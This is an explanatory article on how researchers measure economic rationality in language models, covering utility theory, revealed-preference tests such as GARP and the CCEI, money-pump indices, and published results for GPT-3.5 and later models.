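# How to Measure Economic Rationality in Language Model Behaviour

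## What economic rationality means and how a language model makes a choice

Economic rationality is a standard for judging choices that economists developed for consumers and investors. A rational agent has consistent preferences and, from the options within its means, picks the one that best satisfies them. In recent years, researchers have applied this standard to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They do not all define rationality the same way, so a model can meet one definition and fail another.

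Suppose a user asks a model to invest her savings for a year in one of two portfolios. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. Portfolio B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%, so its returns are higher on average but vary more. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses this pair as its illustration. If the model picks B, has it chosen rationally?

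An economist would want to see more choices. One choice of B over A proves nothing, but if the model also picks A over a third portfolio, C, and C over B, no ranking of the three fits its choices. A statistician might ask for the model's probabilities and check that they are consistent. A 30% chance that B loses money and an 80% chance that it doesn't are inconsistent, because they add up to more than 100%. The user cares whether the choice suits her own purpose. If she cannot afford to lose more than a tenth of her savings, B is about twice as likely as A to lose her more than that (14% against 7%, if returns follow a bell curve). A psychologist would swap the portfolios' labels, or describe the same risk as a chance of loss instead of a chance of gain, and see whether the answer changed.

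### Preference, utility and expected utility

An agent prefers B to A if it takes B to be more choice-worthy than A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat preference as a judgment that explains choice, while a view popular among economists identifies preference with choice behaviour. Experiments on language models record choices, so they mostly suit the second view.

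A utility function gives each option a number, such that the agent picks the available option with the highest number. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent needs probabilities too. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has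 an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A utility function for risky choices therefore has to record how much better one outcome is than another, not just how they rank.

Likewise, either portfolio can be a rational choice, depending on how much the investor dislikes risk. One simple rule scores a portfolio as its expected return minus *k* times its variance (the square of the standard deviation), where a higher *k* means a stronger dislike of risk. Portfolio A scores 0.05 − 0.01*k* and portfolio B scores 0.12 − 0.04*k*, so B scores higher for investors whose *k* is below about 2.3, and A scores higher for more cautious investors.

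A rational agent can be unselfish. If it consistently prefers giving money to charity over spending it on dinners, it has a valid utility function. Utility is also different from money. The encyclopedia cites Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a ticket that offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for it can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. A model therefore doesn't fail a test of rationality just because it turns down the bet with the higher average payout or splits a windfall with a stranger.

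### Consistency and correctness

An agent is consistent when its own choices or statements agree with each other. Judging whether they are correct requires comparing them with a right answer that comes from outside the agent. Buchanan and Foster argue that a model can reason well enough to answer factual questions correctly and still show no stable preference when choosing between competing goals, because no choice between such goals is correct in the abstract.

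Representation theorems connect consistency to utility. Such a theorem lists some axioms, meaning conditions on choices or preferences, and proves that behaviour obeys them if and only if some objective accounts for it. In the simplest case there are finitely many options and two axioms: completeness (the agent can compare any two options) and transitivity (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). A utility function exists exactly when both hold. Unsurprisingly, an agent that ranks options by a number cannot have circular preferences. The converse, that preferences satisfying both axioms can be represented by a utility function, is the useful half for measurement. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once a model has passed such a check, no further test of the same data can show it to be irrational in that sense. Other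 theorems cover stated probabilities, choices among gambles, and purchases from budgets, where the condition is called GARP.

The theorem does not specify an objective. A model that always picked the portfolio with the lowest return and the highest risk would pass, and Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom even if its beliefs and utility function are both terrible. Passing also does not show that the model contains a utility function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds the published results sensitive to prompt, model version and subject matter, and recommends treating them as diagnostics of a trained system. This seems right, because the theorem covers only the choices the researcher collected, and a reworded prompt produces new ones.

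Correctness is easier to judge when the goal is fixed. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) defines irrationality as the gap in utility between the reasoning strategy a model uses and its rational counterpart, which separates bad reasoning from bad values. Advice on savings seldom has such a clear goal, and two studies from 2026 handle this difficulty in opposite ways.

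*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside norm, life cycle theory, which is the standard economic account of how a person should save and invest over a working life and retirement. The researchers had 1,000 US adults write prompts asking for financial advice, put the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated the lives of people who followed the answers. The advice would move most respondents closer to the theory than their own behaviour was. For example, virtually everyone in the simulation had a savings buffer above $10,000 by the age of 30. But the advice fell short of the theory by bunching at round numbers and by recommending sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even to people with enough cash to avoid them. Someone who rejects life cycle theory can also reject these verdicts.

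*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) examines investment advice without defining a correct portfolio. Ross and Lo gave GPT-4o and three models of the GPT-5.4 family 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products, then fitted a statistical model that predicted each recommendation from the client's details. For most of the models, the client's self-reported risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income carried very little. The largest model, GPT-5.4, spread the weight more evenly. Ross and Lo argue that reasonable advisers disagree about exact allocations, but that no sound method could rely almost entirely on one questionnaire answer. Risk tolerance ought to count for a good deal, so how much weight is too much is debatable. Still, a model that always recommends shares to "aggressive" clients and bonds to "conservative" ones may be giving bad advice,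 even though it is highly consistent.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated norm, and it can be a failure of consistency or of correctness. Examples in people include loss aversion (a loss weighs more than an equal gain) and anchoring (an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself). A model is inconsistent if it reverses its choice because the wording changed, and incorrect if an anchor pulls its estimate away from a known quantity. Random mistakes in both directions are noise, which a researcher has to separate from systematic departures before calling anything a bias.

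### How a language model chooses

The researcher writes a prompt that describes the options and says how to answer. The model reads it as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. If the prompt is to answer with a single letter, A or B, that token is the choice.

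Suppose the score for "B" exceeds the score for "A" by 1 and every other token has negligible probability. At temperature 1, the model answers B in 73% of runs. With the same scores, it answers B in 88% of runs at temperature 0.5, in 62% at temperature 2, and practically always as the temperature approaches zero.

Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is identical to a standard model in economics, the random utility model, in which a person picks the option with the highest sum of a fixed utility and a random shock. Economists have to infer the fixed part from people's choices, but they can read it directly from the scores of an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. For closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Buchanan and Foster ask the same question many times and estimate the scores from how often the model gives each answer, much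 as one would with human subjects. Calling the scores utilities is problematic because they attach to the letter "B" as well as to the portfolio it stands for. Buchanan and Foster also found that moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it.

Because a language model's answers are sampled, a researcher must decide what counts as its choice. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each in 60% of runs. Its majority choices give a consistent ranking of A, B, C. But if the researcher asks each question only once, the three answers will form a cycle 24% of the time. Sampling once per question can therefore make a model look irrational when it only has weak preferences and a temperature above zero.

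In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Each new token depends on those already written, so two runs may reach the final letter by different arguments. The scores at a single point therefore no longer summarise the choice, and repeated sampling is the practical way to measure it. Buchanan and Foster compare their one-token choices to fast, associative thinking in people. A user who lets a model reason about her savings is relying on a different process, and the difference can affect how rational the choices are. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that spent extra tokens on reasoning complied much better with the axioms of expected utility.

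Some differences between a language model and a human subject help the experimenter. People tire, remember their earlier answers and try to look consistent. A model can face the same question thousands of times with no memory of earlier answers, as in the simulations of Choukhmane and colleagues, where every query was independent. Andrews notes that testing axioms requires many choice problems, which is a nuisance with human subjects but practical with a model because synthetic problems and answers cost little to generate.

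With fresh repetitions, it may be unclear whose preferences the researcher is measuring. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT, Gemini and Llama models all changed their risk profile when the prompt assigned them a persona, though by different amounts. A model that answers cautiously as a retiree and boldly as a young trader is not contradicting itself. Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch.

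Another difference is that experimenters commonly pay people according to their choices, so a careless answer can cost them money. A model neither gains nor loses by its answer, whatever sum the prompt mentions. Its training data may also have included the test. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, think this likely in their own experiments, because the models finished training after the human results were public. Such a model could be repeating the textbook answer, or the typical human one, without having any preference that would carry over to a new problem.

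### Four definitions

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that each field's definition of rationality covers only some aspects of it. Most experiments on economic choice use one of four definitions.

| Definition | What the researcher observes | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit some utility function | Purchases from budgets, or picks between pairs of options | No single utility function accounts for all the choices |
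| Probabilities cohere, and choices follow from them | Stated probabilities for related events, sometimes with bets or decisions | The probabilities contradict one another, or the choices contradict the probabilities |
| The model does well by a goal it was given | Profit, score or another result under that goal | The result falls short of the best attainable one |
| The model has few cognitive biases | Answers to problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, or that have a known answer | The answers shift systematically with the detail, or away from the known answer |

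Tests of utility functions and of coherent probabilities need no answer key, so they are simple to run, but a model with bad values can easily pass them. Tests of performance need a written goal. Tests of bias need agreement on which details are irrelevant, which is sometimes hard to reach. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended a higher share of equities when they labelled an otherwise identical prompt as coming from a man. Most people would call gender irrelevant here, though an actuary might argue that it matters because men and women differ in life expectancy.

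### A rational agent or a realistic stand-in

These measurements matter in practice because people already hand economic decisions to models. According to surveys cited by Choukhmane and colleagues, around half of US and UK adults use language models for financial guidance. In May, the US brokerage Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account to trade shares and to a virtual card to make purchases. It warned that agents can make errors and misinterpret instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published in November, describes a payment system that lets agents complete purchases, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States. Each purchase must pass a security check that guards against fraud but does not assess whether the agent chose the right thing to buy.

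*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) treats such delegation as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another with imperfect information and perhaps different aims. The agent has to infer the user's preferences from prompts, past behaviour and personal details. Where the instructions don't settle a choice, the model's own defaults do. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so models from different companies would choose different portfolios given the same vague instruction. Inconsistent preferences can also lose the user money. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can lead it through that cycle repeatedly, taking a little of the user's money each time.

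Other researchers want models to stand in for people in simulated surveys, markets and economies. A model that always chooses rationally is poorly suited to that purpose. Saxena and colleagues compared eight language models with human data and with ten "decision models", a newer type of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. One test reused a field experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between a standard post and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap widened, the share of applicants choosing each job changed gradually, whereas the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. On a survey about household spending, all but two of the language models matched the human answers less closely than an even spread over the seven possible replies.

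Human irrationality explains only part of the difference. Perfectly consistent people who value working from home differently would also produce a gradual curve as a group, so part of what the models lack is variety of taste. Error contributes separately. An estimated 25–30% of the job applicants were not paying attention and chose at random, while nearly all the models showed inattention below 10%, and most were close to zero. Low inattention is good for a user who delegates her savings to a model, but a researcher who wants to predict how real applicants behave has to add inattention to the model's choices.

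*Machine Spirits* (2026) placed 15 language models in simulated asset markets and reports that some of them reproduced human results more faithfully than rational expectations, the usual assumption that traders forecast as well as the available information allows. But matching human errors is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model can reproduce the size of an error without reproducing its cause, and a simulation that changes the circumstances depends on the cause. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models told to act like humans reproduced human biases accurately. However, the human participants' attachment to the status quo did not vary with the complexity of the preceding conversation, and most of the simulations failed to reproduce this.

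Language models may not become better stand-ins for people as they become more capable. Saxena and colleagues warn that frontier models often become "hyper-rational" on economic benchmarks, which makes them less like the people they are meant to represent. They recommend training stand-ins directly on records of human choices.

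## Choices from budgets that fit some utility function

Economists have a standard experiment to test whether some utility function fits a person's choices, and researchers now run it on language models. The subject receives an income and a list of prices, and divides the income between two or more goods. In the next round the prices change, and so do the bundles of goods the subject can afford. After 25 or 50 rounds, the researcher knows what the subject bought and what else it could have afforded each time, and can check whether the purchases contradict one another.

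For language models, the income is usually 100 points and the prices are exchange rates. In one round a point might buy two units of good A or one unit of good B, and in the next round one unit of A or three of B. The goods can be almost anything the subject might want more of, such as meat and tomatoes, or money for itself and money for a stranger.

### Revealed preference and GARP

Let xₜ be the bundle that the agent buys in round t, and pₜ the prices in that round. The bundle's cost, pₜ·xₜ, is the sum of each quantity times its price. If the agent buys xₜ when another bundle xₛ costs no more (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ), the purchase directly reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ. If xₛ costs strictly less, the revealed preference is strict, because the agent could have bought xₛ and spent the change on a little more of everything. Purchases can also reveal a preference indirectly, through a chain. If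 the agent directly reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂ and for x₂ over x₃, it indirectly reveals one for x₁ over x₃, even if it could not have afforded x₃ when it bought x₁.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out circular preferences. If the purchases reveal a preference for xₜ over xₛ, directly or through a chain, they must not also reveal a strict direct preference for xₛ over xₜ. So in the round when the agent bought xₛ, xₜ must have cost at least as much.

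Suppose an agent has an income of 10. At prices of (1, 2) it buys the bundle (2, 4), meaning two units of the first good and four of the second. The prices then switch to (2, 1) and it buys (4, 2).

| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

In each round, the agent spent 10 when the other round's bundle cost 8. Its purchases reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates GARP.

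The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if an agent's purchases satisfy GARP, then some continuous, increasing and concave utility function exists for which every purchase was the best the agent could afford. If the purchases violate GARP, no such function exists, even if it doesn't have to be concave. The theorem must exclude flat utility functions, because a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases.

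Afriat's theorem also supplies a set of inequalities that a computer can check. The purchases satisfy GARP if and only if each round t has a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of rounds,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility the agent reached in round t, and λₜ is the value of an extra unit of money in that round. In the example, the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, so each utility would have to be lower than the other. Andrews notes that when a solution does exist, many different utility functions may fit the same purchases.

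### The critical cost efficiency index

A single careless purchase in 25 rounds can violate GARP. Most studies therefore also report a measure of how serious the violations are, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The researcher shrinks every budget by a factor e, and counts xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ. A smaller e leaves fewer comparisons, and eventually none of them conflict. The index is the point at which the conflicts disappear:

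CCEI = sup{e ∈ [0, 1] : the purchases satisfy GARP when e scales every budget}

("Sup" is the least upper bound, in practice the largest such e.) In the example, a factor of 0.9 gives the agent a notional budget of 9 in each round, which still covers the bundle it passed over, priced at 8. Below a factor of 0.8, the budget no longer covers that bundle in either round, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 0.8.

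### Rules that pass without weighing anything

An agent with an income of 10 that always spends half of it on each good buys (5, 2.5) at prices (1, 2) and (2.5, 5) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle would have cost 12.5 at the other prices, which is more than its income, so the purchases do not conflict.

The same agent passes at any prices and over any number of rounds. Splitting its income equally between the two goods gives the largest possible product of their quantities, so the agent behaves exactly as if it were maximising the Cobb-Douglas utility function U = (quantity of A) × (quantity of B). Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives the general Cobb-Douglas formula, under which the agent spends a fixed share of its income on each good. A two-line program can do this without any information about what the goods are and score a perfect 1.

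An agent that puts every point into account A also passes GARP. If accounts A and B are equally likely to pay out, this agent gives up a larger prize at the same odds whenever A has the worse exchange rate. Passing GARP does not rule out this mistake, but stricter versions of the test would detect it. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, point out that researchers can calculate the same index for narrower families of utility functions, such as expected utility, and Andrews proposes a joint test of beliefs and preferences.

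### How hard the test is

Passing the test is weak evidence of utility maximisation if almost any behaviour would pass. A test's power is its chance of detecting an agent that isn't maximising anything. Researchers usually estimate it by simulating agents that pick a random point on each budget line and calculating the share that violate GARP.

In the two-budget example, a random agent fails if it spends more than two-thirds of its money on the more expensive good in both rounds. This happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3, so the agent passes 89% of the time. More rounds make the test harder because any pair of rounds may conflict. There are 300 pairs in 25 rounds and 1,225 in 50. The budgets also have to cross, because an agent that spends everything cannot contradict itself if the second round offers the same prices and a larger income.

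There are also more ways to fail the test with three or more goods than with two. With two goods, any circle of preferences contains a direct conflict between two rounds. With three or more, purchases can also form a longer circle in which no two rounds conflict. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets for three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI across all 154 was 0.870.

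Simulated random agents are a weak benchmark, though. Echenique describes a consumer who spends 98% of income on the second of three goods in one mood and 98% on the third in the other. If the prices are (1, 1, 0.1) in the first mood and (1, 0.1, 1) in the second, the CCEI is about 0.2. If the prices in the second mood are (0.1, 1, 1) instead, there is no violation. Random agents would fail equally often on both pairs of budgets, so simulating them would not reveal that the second pair fails to detect the change of mood.

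### GPT-3.5 in four domains

The first study to run this experiment on a language model was Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time and long since replaced. They told it to act as a human decision maker and to choose what it liked most, then gave it 25 rounds with random prices and two goods. The goods depended on the domain:

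- Risk: payouts from two risky assets.
- Time: money today and money in a month.
- Social: money for the decision maker and money for a randomly matched stranger.
- Food: meat and tomatoes.

They repeated each set of 25 rounds 100 times at temperature 0, for a total of 10,000 decisions. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample to do the same tasks. In their simulation, 99.9% of random agents violated GARP, so the test was demanding enough to detect purely random choices.

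| Domain | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | Average CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Average CCEI, people | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Under the standard wording, GPT-3.5 scored higher than the human subjects in every domain and higher than the averages from earlier human experiments, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 made no significant difference to the score, though at temperature 1 nearly a tenth of the answers were unusable.

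The score was much less robust to the wording of prices. The standard prompt gave them as "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues expressed the same budgets as "Y points = 1 unit", the average CCEI fell in every domain. In the social domain, 88% of runs scored below 0.9, and the model tended to buy relatively more of a good as its price rose. Replacing the free choice with a menu of 11 points on the budget line also lowered the scores. A coarse menu can make even a utility maximiser violate GARP, so the menu itself may account for some of that fall. But both changes lowered GPT-3.5's scores more than people's.

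Chen and colleagues suggest that when the format was unfamiliar, the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". That can only be part of the explanation, because an agent that always split its points equally would have scored 1. To score as low as it did, the model must have switched between rules from round to round.

Chen and colleagues worried that GPT-3.5 might have scored well by choosing corners of the budget or some other fixed spot, so they checked whether it bought less of a good when its price rose. It did so more reliably than people, with a rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity of −0.95 to −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for the human subjects. This evidence is not decisive, because an agent that always splits its money equally between the goods has a correlation of exactly −1.

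The fitted utility functions give a better clue. For each domain, Chen and colleagues estimated the weight on one of the two goods and a curvature, which governs how readily the agent swaps one good for the other. For GPT-3.5, the weight was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains and the curvature between 0.47 and 0.52. People's weights and curvatures varied far more across domains. For example, their weight was 0.74 on their own money against a stranger's and 0.58 on meat against tomatoes.

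One simple rule would produce almost the same numbers. An agent that divides its points in proportion to the two exchange rates (if a point buys two units of A or one of B, two-thirds of the points go to A) has a weight and a curvature of exactly 0.5, whatever the goods are. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 used this rule, but it treats itself and a stranger just as it treats meat and tomatoes, so it is probably responding to the numbers in the prompt. Chen and colleagues describe it as more concerned for others than people are, but on this reading that apparent concern would result from how it responds to the exchange rates.

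### Later models and moral questions

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o averaged 1.000 for risk and 0.994 for social choices, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.000 and 0.999. Two small open-weight models did a little worse overall: Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.953 and 0.968, and Qwen2.5-7B 0.980 and 0.994. Llama scored lower than Chen and colleagues' human subjects in the risk task, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than them in both tasks.

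Wang and colleagues also replaced the open question with a menu of 21 options. The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed. Llama's fell to 0.853 for risk and 0.936 for social choices, and Qwen's to 0.902 and 0.916. A 21-option menu is therefore not an obstacle in itself, and by 2025 the larger models no longer showed GPT-3.5's weakness with menus, though small ones still did. Putting all 25 questions into one prompt also lowered the small models' scores, but assigning personas changed no model's score. Wang and colleagues did not test the reworded prices that had caused GPT-3.5 the most trouble in the social domain, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o would have coped with them.

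Tests of GARP on the models in use in late 2026 are hard to find. Older models' success on these tests may not carry over to budgets in practical work. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), where agents spend a budget on research tools, GPT-5.4 bought the expensive research its questions required in only 3 of 115 attempts, even when it had twice the money it needed.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the method to moral questions instead of goods and money. He asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to use personal data without consent for a large benefit to society. Each answer was a number from 0 to 5. In each of 161 rounds, a different linear constraint limited which combinations of answers were possible, much as prices limit which bundles a consumer can buy. Unlike ordinary prices,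 the constraint's coefficients could be negative, because more agreement with a moral claim isn't always better.

Because models often make arithmetic mistakes, Seror gave them a list of 100 combinations that satisfied the constraint, drawn at random, and asked them to choose one. A model with perfectly stable views could then violate GARP because its favourite combination was missing from the list. He therefore compared each model's consistency index with those of simulated agents that chose at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if its index was higher than those of 95% of the agents.

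Seven of the 39 models passed: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Sonnet, a GPT-4 preview from January 2024, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen1.5-110B and Mixtral 8x22B. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have passed, so some of the consistency is real. But this standard could not distinguish the other 32 from noise, and size doesn't seem to explain which models passed, since Llama 3.2 1B is very small.

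The models that passed also had fairly neutral estimated ideal answers, between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always picked the listed combination nearest the midpoint would look highly consistent without taking a position on anything, much like a consumer that splits its money equally. Seror cautions that the consistency may reflect imitation of moral talk, which his method cannot distinguish from principled reasoning.

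### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Many empirical papers interpret a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that a consumer "wastes" 20% of her income. Echenique objects that waste implies some goal that she could have reached with less money. The obvious goal is utility, but a CCEI below 1 means that no utility function fits her choices.

Polisson and Quah interpret the CCEI more carefully. If it is 0.8, there is a utility function for which the consumer could never have saved materially more than 20% in any round while reaching the same utility. For every well-behaved utility function, there is also at least one round in which she could have saved almost 20%. They see no difficulty in interpreting the index this way. Echenique accepts this wording, which appeared in an earlier version of their paper, and recommends that applied researchers adopt it. Both sides therefore agree on how to interpret the index, and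 describing it loosely as wasted income is hard to defend.

Echenique also objects to how the CCEI ranks consumers, and this objection is more damaging to comparisons between models and people. Suppose Alice spends 10% of her income on one good and 90% on another for nine periods, then reverses the shares in the tenth. Bob switches between the same two patterns every period. Alice's preferences seem much more stable, but at the prices in Echenique's example both have a CCEI of 0.8. The index depends on how far the budgets must shrink to break every circle, not on how many circles there are. In another of his examples, the consumer whose preferences change more from one period to the next gets the higher score.

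Researchers also have no agreed threshold for a good score. The economist Hal Varian proposed 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", and Chen and colleagues used that cut-off to decide which runs to fit with a utility function. A 2022 study by Nitsch and colleagues, cited by Aguiar and Kashaev, found the index highly sensitive to experimental design.

Despite these objections, GPT-3.5 was very consistent under the standard wording, since most of its runs had no violations. But the objections make it unwise to interpret the gap between 0.998 and 0.980 as an amount of rationality, or to compare scores from experiments with different budgets. Echenique advises reporting several measures side by side. Chen and colleagues did this, and GPT-3.5 did better than people on all of them.

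### Money pumps and exact violations

One of those other measures puts a price on inconsistency. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, ask how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In the worked example, a trader who owns the bundle (2, 4) sells it to the agent for 10 in the first round and buys (4, 2) on the market for 8. In the second round he sells the agent (4, 2) for 10 and buys back (2, 4) for 8. He now has the bundle he started with and a profit of 4. The money pump index is this profit as a share of what the agent spent:

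MPI = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ

The sums cover every purchase in the cycle, with the first bundle following the last. Here the index is 4/20, or 0.2, which equals 1 minus the CCEI only because the two rounds are mirror images. Echenique gives another pair of purchases with a CCEI of 0.8, in which the agent spends 1 each time but could have bought the other bundle for 0.5 in one round and 0.8 in the other. The trader then makes 0.5 plus 0.2, or 0.7, out of total spending of 2, so the money pump index is 0.35. It is higher than 1 minus the CCEI because the CCEI reflects only the smaller saving, while the money pump index counts both.

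Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 US households. Of these, 396 violated GARP at least once, but the violations were typically small, with an index of about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month.

The index is hard to use in practice because it applies to one circle of purchases at a time, and 26 purchases can form more than 10²⁵ circles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment published under the same title, showed that finding the average or median over all violations is computationally hard. They proposed using the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find efficiently.

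Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, calculate the most that a trader could extract over all rounds without losing money in any round. The no-loss condition is necessary because some money pumps involve nothing irrational. A consumer who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and then (2, 2) at prices (2, 2) could have saved money by buying the larger bundle first, when prices were lower, but may have wanted it for a later holiday. GARP allows this behaviour, and a trader could profit from it only by accepting a loss in the first round.

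This measure also distinguishes Alice from Bob, whose CCEIs are equal. With an income of 1 in each of the ten periods, the trader can extract 0.6 from Alice and 3 from Bob. The total loss is arguably more relevant than the CCEI for a user who delegates repeated purchases to a model, though it assumes a trader who can exploit every mistake.

Andrews still favours the CCEI for training. He suggests penalising a model by 1 minus its CCEI, which calls for a measure that changes smoothly as the model's choices change. The money pump indices of Echenique and colleagues and of Smeulders and colleagues can change abruptly. One flaw of the CCEI is that it can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose an agent spends 10 on the bundle (4, 6) at prices (1, 1), and 16 on (6, 4) at prices (2, 1). At the first prices, (6, 4) would also have cost 10. At the second, (4, 6) would have cost only 14. These choices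 violate GARP, but the CCEI is 1 because the slightest reduction of the first budget removes the conflict.

Andrews proves a lemma on when researchers can ignore this problem. The prices in each round must be independent random draws from a continuous distribution. Each choice must depend only on that round's prices and income, and the income must be fixed or independent of the prices. The agent must also spend all its income. A CCEI of 1 then means, with probability 1, that the purchases satisfy GARP.

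The proof relies on exact ties, such as the 10 and 10 above, having zero probability when prices are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Once the agent has chosen a bundle in one round, only a very thin set of prices in another round would make that bundle cost exactly the other round's income. Without ties, every comparison in a circle is strict, so the researcher can shrink all the budgets a little without breaking the circle. Any violation therefore puts the CCEI below 1.

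Experiments on language models can easily break these conditions. Rounded exchange rates make ties possible. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, each prompt included the earlier questions and answers, so a model's choice could depend on the prices of previous rounds. A computer can check GARP directly on 25 purchases almost instantly, so researchers don't need to assume that ties are rare, though they may be in practice.

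## Choices between pairs of options and the axioms of expected utility

A budget experiment needs goods with prices and quantities. Many choices have neither, such as those between two job offers or two government policies. Researchers therefore also ask a model which of two options it prefers. The answers show whether a utility function fits the model's preferences and, when the options are gambles, whether the model weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

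### The four axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles, which economists call lotteries, satisfy four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose an agent has no preference between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $120. If it is indifferent, raising the certain amount to $51 should make it prefer the certain amount. If it prefers $51 to $50 but still has no preference between $51 and the gamble, it has a gap in its preferences, which violates completeness. An experiment that forces the model to pick one of two options cannot record such a gap directly.

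Transitivity rules out circular preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The psychologist Amos Tversky tested it in 1969 with five gambles. The first, A, offers a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each of the next four raises the chance by 1/24 and cuts the prize by 25 cents, so the last, E, offers an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, because the prize is bigger each time. But the difference in probability between A and E is too large to ignore, so she picks E over A, which violates transitivity.

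Continuity rules out infinitely strong preferences. If an agent prefers $100 to $50 and $50 to nothing, there must be some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between $50 for certain and a gamble that pays $100 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. A cautious agent might be indifferent at *p* = 0.8. An agent that refuses the gamble at every probability below 100%, even 99.9999%, violates continuity.

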